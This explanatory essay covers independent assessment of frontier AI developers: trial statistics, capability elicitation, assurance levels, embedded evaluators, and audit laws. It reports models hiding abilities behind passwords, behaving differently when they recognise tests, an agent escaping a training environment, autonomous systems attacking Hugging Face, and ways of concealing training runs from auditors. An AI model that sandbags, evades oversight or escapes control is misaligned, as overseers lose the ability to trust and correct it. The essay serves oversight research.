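An assessor can test some claims about a model's behaviour by running the model many times and counting the failures. Even if there are none, the model's failure rate could still be unacceptable in use, so these claims are harder to settle than they look.

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Because this is below 5%, an assessor who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

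For small failure rates, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. The earlier figures for KPMG's agent and the sandbox use this calculation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

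Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. Three million trials are feasible if each is short. A thousand copies of the model could finish in three weeks if each trial took ten minutes, but they would need nearly three years if each were an eight-hour research task, and by then the developer would have replaced the model.

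To claim a failure rate below 1% after one failure, an assessor needs about 475 trials instead of 300. The developer can't validly start again and report only a clean run, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about an even chance of at least one clean run if the 300 trials are repeated 14 times. The assessor therefore needs a record of every run, including those the developer abandoned.

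The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes ten scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the model behaves the same way on every run of a scenario, the 300 trials count as only ten independent ones. Ten clean results rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

Results from even a large independent sample apply only to the kind of situation it came from. Attackers look for the one request that works and then repeat it, so a model's average performance on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how well it resists attack. Nobody can stage three million realistic attempts at a catastrophe, so for the worst outcomes developers have to combine evidence about several safeguards, as in the safety cases described earlier.

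### Abilities that testers fail to find

Capability thresholds reverse the usual incentives of testing. A tank maker wants its tank to withstand pressure, but a developer that wants to stay below a threshold needs its model to do badly on the test. A test run with little effort is then more likely to give the result the developer wants.

Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*, and it takes skill. The result depends on the instructions, the tools the model can use, how long it can work and whether the testers train it further for the task. A model that fails may therefore still have an ability that these testers, with these methods, didn't bring out, whereas success proves that it has the ability.

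The result of a capability test also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 2% of the time. If testers give it ten attempts, it has an 82% chance of failing every time, so they would probably record that it couldn't do the task. Over 200 attempts, it has a more than 98% chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough for someone who can recognise a correct answer.

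Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt included a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without it. Further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging for assessors who are allowed to train the model, though a real model's hidden abilities may be harder to recover than ones that researchers hid on purpose. An assessor who can only prompt the model has a much weaker basis for reporting that it lacks an ability.

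Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report and says recognition may be more common than it believes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. More trials can't correct for a difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. If a model is more careful during tests, three million trials will give a precise estimate of its behaviour there, but not of its behaviour in use.

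### Claims an assessor can still check

One of Anthropic's safety goals shows what a checkable commitment can look like. In February 2026 the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its *bug bounty* (a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses) combined.

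Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. An outside assessor could look at both sets of findings and decide whether the comparison was fair. The assessor might ask why Anthropic used bounties on its biological weapons filters when the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. A favourable verdict would establish that the system did at least as well as the bounty hunters, which is a much narrower claim than resistance to a hostile government.

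Many broader commitments contain a narrower claim of this kind:

| What a developer might promise | What an assessor could certify |
|---|---|
| "We test our models for dangerous capabilities" | The developer ran a named set of tests on an identified version before release and disclosed every run |
| "The model refuses dangerous requests" | It had no failures in 3,000 independent trials from a described set of requests, so its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.1% |
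| "The model can't do this" | A team with a stated budget, tools and permission to train the model failed to make it do so |
| "We log all critical development work" | Logs existed for all 300 training runs in a random sample, so at least about 99% of runs have them |
| "AI hasn't doubled our rate of progress" | Growth on a fixed index over a fixed period was below a stated limit, with all internal models included |
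| "The remaining risk is acceptable" | Nothing yet, because assessors have no agreed limit and no agreed way to measure the risk |

The narrower claim about progress doesn't identify the cause, so a developer might cross the limit just by buying more computers. That may be acceptable for an early warning. Developers could also set the decision rule in advance. If Anthropic had promised to treat any main indicator above 1.8 as crossing the threshold, the figure of 1.97 would have established in August that the threshold had been crossed.

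## Who assesses frontier developers and who oversees the assessors

Outsiders learned of the 1.97 figure only because Anthropic had let METR read a non-public version of its risk report. A decision rule is of little use if nobody outside the company can check the number it applies to. For the most part, developers still decide which outsiders get access and what they see, although a few US states have started to legislate on audits.

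### Four levels of assurance

An assessor who spent three weeks sending prompts to a model and one who spent a year reading internal records can both claim to have audited the developer. Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) in January 2026 to make such differences visible. At higher levels, the auditor sees more information and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
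|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals; samples of training logs; safety cases; staff from several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; long-running concealment |
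| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; any process or decision | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

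An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 should hold up even if a rich and determined company cheats at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues envision using it for tasks such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

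If a developer claims that it has done no large training run in secret, an auditor at AAL-1 has little more than the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor can check the company's records of how it allocated its chips and a sample of its training logs, but the sample won't include a run that the company left out of its records.

An AAL-3 auditor can compare a company's logged computing with its total capacity. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logged jobs used 68 million, the other 4 million could be idle time and repairs, or a secret run on 50,000 chips for 80 hours, and the auditor has the authority to find out which.

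This calculation fails if someone has altered the logs or if the company owns chips it never declared. At AAL-4, auditors would therefore test the hardware, destroying some chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing power.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors at every level to consider how their findings relate to the company as a whole. An auditor who is right about one model can still be wrong about the developer, a mistake they call an *abstraction error*. For example, the public version of a model may have good safeguards while employees use an internal version with wider permissions. A company may also protect its customer interface well but its training servers badly. A thief who steals the model's weights from those servers can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor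 tested.

They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judged that some assessments had already reached AAL-1, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend partly on technology that isn't ready. AAL-3 needs training records that a company can't change without detection, and a much better understanding of what happens inside a model. AAL-4 would need chips that provide verifiable evidence of what they were running. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

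The audits also face organisational obstacles. An AAL-3 audit requires several accredited auditors, funding from a source other than the developer, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. Even AAL-2 requires an accredited lead auditor, so strictly speaking, nobody can complete an AAL-2 audit until an accreditation programme exists.

The cost seems manageable for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues put it, very roughly, at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

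### Assessors inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while employees use a model internally, and many depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but an agent's escape from OpenAI's training environment in September further supports it.

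In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six members of METR's staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic said it couldn't veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank can't ask its regulator's examiners to leave.

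Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment had a narrow purpose but removed most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether any findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

This is much better than silent editing. A reader knows that the conclusion rests on hidden evidence and roughly what kind.

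### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each project:

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
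| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One public report, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

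According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team is about a third of Apollo Research's staff, based on Brundage and colleagues' January estimate.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

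Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that the monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the logs show the gap, Apollo Research can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects the company from unverified staff claims, but it is least helpful to readers when the company's records are poor.

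Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use, along with the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

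Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The public will therefore learn nothing specific about the internal model, even though internal use is one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version.

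NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers considered the program far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might deter someone who wants to report a manager.

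OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### Independent of the money but not of the access

Transluce, like METR at Anthropic, is taking no payment for its work. OpenAI covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. This removes the dependence on fees, but both assessors still need the developer's consent. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's six weeks end in January, when it also hopes to settle the details of broader access with OpenAI, so a harsh report could make those talks awkward.

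The main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who plan to use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer understand its models is valuable, but a company that helps fix a training run shouldn't later certify it.

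None of the five projects at the two companies is meant to produce a certificate, and they only partly meet the conditions for one. METR's project at OpenAI has a clearly defined object, a single training run. But none of the projects has a pass mark. For instance, one of Apollo Research's claims is that strong tests don't bring out subversion, but assessors have no agreed measure of how strong a test has to be.

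Transluce's project examines the validity of OpenAI's alignment tests. If it finds that the tests miss deception, earlier passes will be weaker evidence of alignment, and any safety case that relied on them will be weaker too. The results of all these projects will also become outdated quickly, because a report on a training run from the autumn may describe a model that OpenAI has replaced by the time anyone reads it.

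The projects are hard to assign to an assurance level. Transluce has some of the access that AAL-2 requires, such as safety case documents, but only for the length of a short AAL-1 audit. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, with interviews and internal data, come closer to AAL-2 but covered only one subject, not the company's safety practices in general.

### The EU's code of practice

No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to admit these assessors. The EU's AI Act does require companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with *systemic risk*, to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. But it does not require assessment by a notified body or CE marking for the models themselves.

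The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can use the code to show how it complies, but following the code doesn't give it a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The AI Office can therefore take the code into account and still conclude that a developer that follows it has broken the law.

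The code asks developers to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two main exceptions. A developer can go without them if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early enough and can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. The developer chooses them and judges whether they qualify, because no accreditation exists for this work. Accrediting more evaluators would make the code stricter in practice, because developers would be less able to use the second exception.

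The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Act gave it the power to fine these developers from August 2026. This potentially makes the AI Office the strongest assessor, because a developer that refuses its request for access risks a fine.

Brundage and colleagues compared which risks different rules cover. The code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. California's and New York's frontier AI laws fully cover only information security. They partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms.

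### Audit laws in three US states

California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they can comply without using any. Illinois has now gone further. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, its SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditors' access, on keeping records and on publishing the results. (The coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the wording of the Illinois bill and supported the California ones.)

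California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for *independent verification organisations*, the state's term for outside assessors of AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

The two laws depend on each other. A register shows who is auditing, but the state has little basis for judging who audits well until the working groups finish. A customer could easily mistake registration for approval. Because the industry uses its terms loosely, an organisation that can't register might call its audits "evaluations" instead.

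Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing assessors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

### Licences, an accord and a declaration

Congress has not decided whether AI evaluators should need a federal licence. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this part was imprecise and would be rewritten, so it isn't clear what would happen to the laws in Illinois and California.

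Licensing assessors would let the government remove a bad one, which nobody can do at present. The main objection is that a slow licensing process could leave developers with nobody to hire if only a few organisations can do the work and each has a few dozen people. Temporary licences for organisations with a record of published assessments would reduce that problem, but would favour those that developers have already chosen to give access.

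The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
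- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) described its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

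The main criticism concerns the third layer. Desai, whose assurance firm Schellman would benefit from stricter rules, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could comply by giving METR access for eleven weeks, or by hiring the firm that designed its controls to spend two weeks confirming that they work.

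Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose business relationships before the work begins, and have their quality reviewed by outsiders. She also argues that neither model testers nor auditors are enough alone, since testers may know little about auditing a company's controls and auditors may know little about models.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way of carrying out the accord but didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. The company had already published its expectations of assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these consist of four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit, but when the finding is that a safety case is weak, it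 mostly protects the developer.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even vaguer about outside assessment. The Next Web reported that signatories promise external testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not. An assessor would struggle to show that a signatory had clearly broken the promise on testing, because the signatory can decide that testing wasn't appropriate.

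### Who would oversee the assessors

These laws and promises mostly concern the developers, and say less about what happens when an assessor does a poor job. The main proposals for oversight deal with different parts of that problem:

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation programme (Brundage and colleagues) | Organisations in the AI evaluation field | Recognise auditors at several tiers and for particular specialities | The field would be setting the standard for its own members |
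| "Auditor of auditors" (Brundage and colleagues) | A non-profit whose standards need final government approval | Hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation | Legislators have to create it and give it access |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | A neutral body | Pool the developers' fees and assign accredited auditors | Developers could stay out |
| Professional certification (UK government) | Professional and standards bodies, with government support | Establish ethics and skills for individual assessors | A skilled assessor may still lack access or independence |

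The UK government compared several options in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, including certifying the methods that assessors use and accrediting their firms. It thought these two were premature, because methods are still changing quickly and an accreditor needs settled standards to examine a firm against. It preferred to start with individual assessors. A group of professional bodies and other organisations would first draft a voluntary code of ethics, then work out which skills an assessor needs. This could later lead to professional certification or registration.

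That order makes sense for competence, since someone who understands statistics and machine learning will remain useful when the tests change. It does little to prevent capture, since the auditors in Gujarat were qualified too. The UK has a large market of firms that assess ordinary business uses of AI, so clients can compare several offers. Frontier developers deal with only a handful of assessors, so the choice of assessor matters more for them and individual qualifications less.

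The clearinghouse directly addresses the choice of assessor, but it cannot assign auditors without a list of accredited ones. The accreditation programme would supply that list, and an "auditor of auditors" could then remove organisations from it. The proposals are therefore more complementary than competing, and the main difficulty is deciding where to start.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, insurers, investors and charities could pay for independent analysis of the number and quality of audits, and publish the results. This would not require legislation. Gerchick and colleagues did something similar for New York's hiring audits and found a report based on random numbers. However, such a review can only use public evidence, and the important evidence about frontier developers is often not public.

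Redaction is a strong reason for a public oversight body. An overseer with a right to read METR's unredacted report could check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, and publish only its verdict. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee's job is to oversee OpenAI, and it has no duty to tell the public whether Transluce did good work.

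Assessors are writing some of their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard covering the conditions evaluators work under, and Transluce will use it to document its terms with OpenAI. If every assessor did this, readers could at least compare the restrictions that different developers place on assessors.

### Is it too early to certify?

The immaturity of assessment methods is a strong argument against early certification. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. A standard written at the start of 2026 might well have required tests of the finished model, because that was common practice. By September, incidents during development had shown that assessors also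 needed to look much earlier. Developers would have been certified under an inadequate test, and the standards committee might have needed years to change it.

Certificates could also create false assurance. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks using only the model's interface and finds no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. On a sales page, that careful finding would probably become "independently audited for cybersecurity". Printing the assurance level on the certificate would help only the very few customers who currently know what AAL-1 means.

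A third worry is that early rules favour established organisations. Under the White House accord, six of the industry's largest companies will meet to work out the standards. They can afford a million-dollar audit more easily than a new competitor can, and Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to take part if assurance costs too much. Established assessors could gain a similar advantage. If accreditation required experience inside a frontier developer, only organisations that OpenAI or Anthropic had previously invited in could qualify.

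The usual reply is that standards mature through use, and that waiting will not show what a good frontier audit looks like. Two historical examples give this some support. Underwriters Laboratories tested for nine years before it published its first standard, and inspectors in Manchester were examining boilers six decades before American engineers produced a common code. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says it will share what it learns from its embedded assessors to help establish good practice.

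Boiler inspectors and fire-door testers learned by assessing things, and formal standards came afterwards. Their example is a reason to assess frontier developers now, and even to require it by law, as Illinois has done, but it gives little reason to issue broad certificates before anyone knows which tests work. Waiting for perfect methods would also be a mistake, because developers will keep training and releasing models in the meantime, and the public would have only the developers' own accounts of how that was going.

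Learning through use also depends on others seeing the results. British engineers could read the Board of Trade's published findings on why each boiler had exploded. If OpenAI redacts why one of its monitors failed, the next assessor may miss the same fault at Google.
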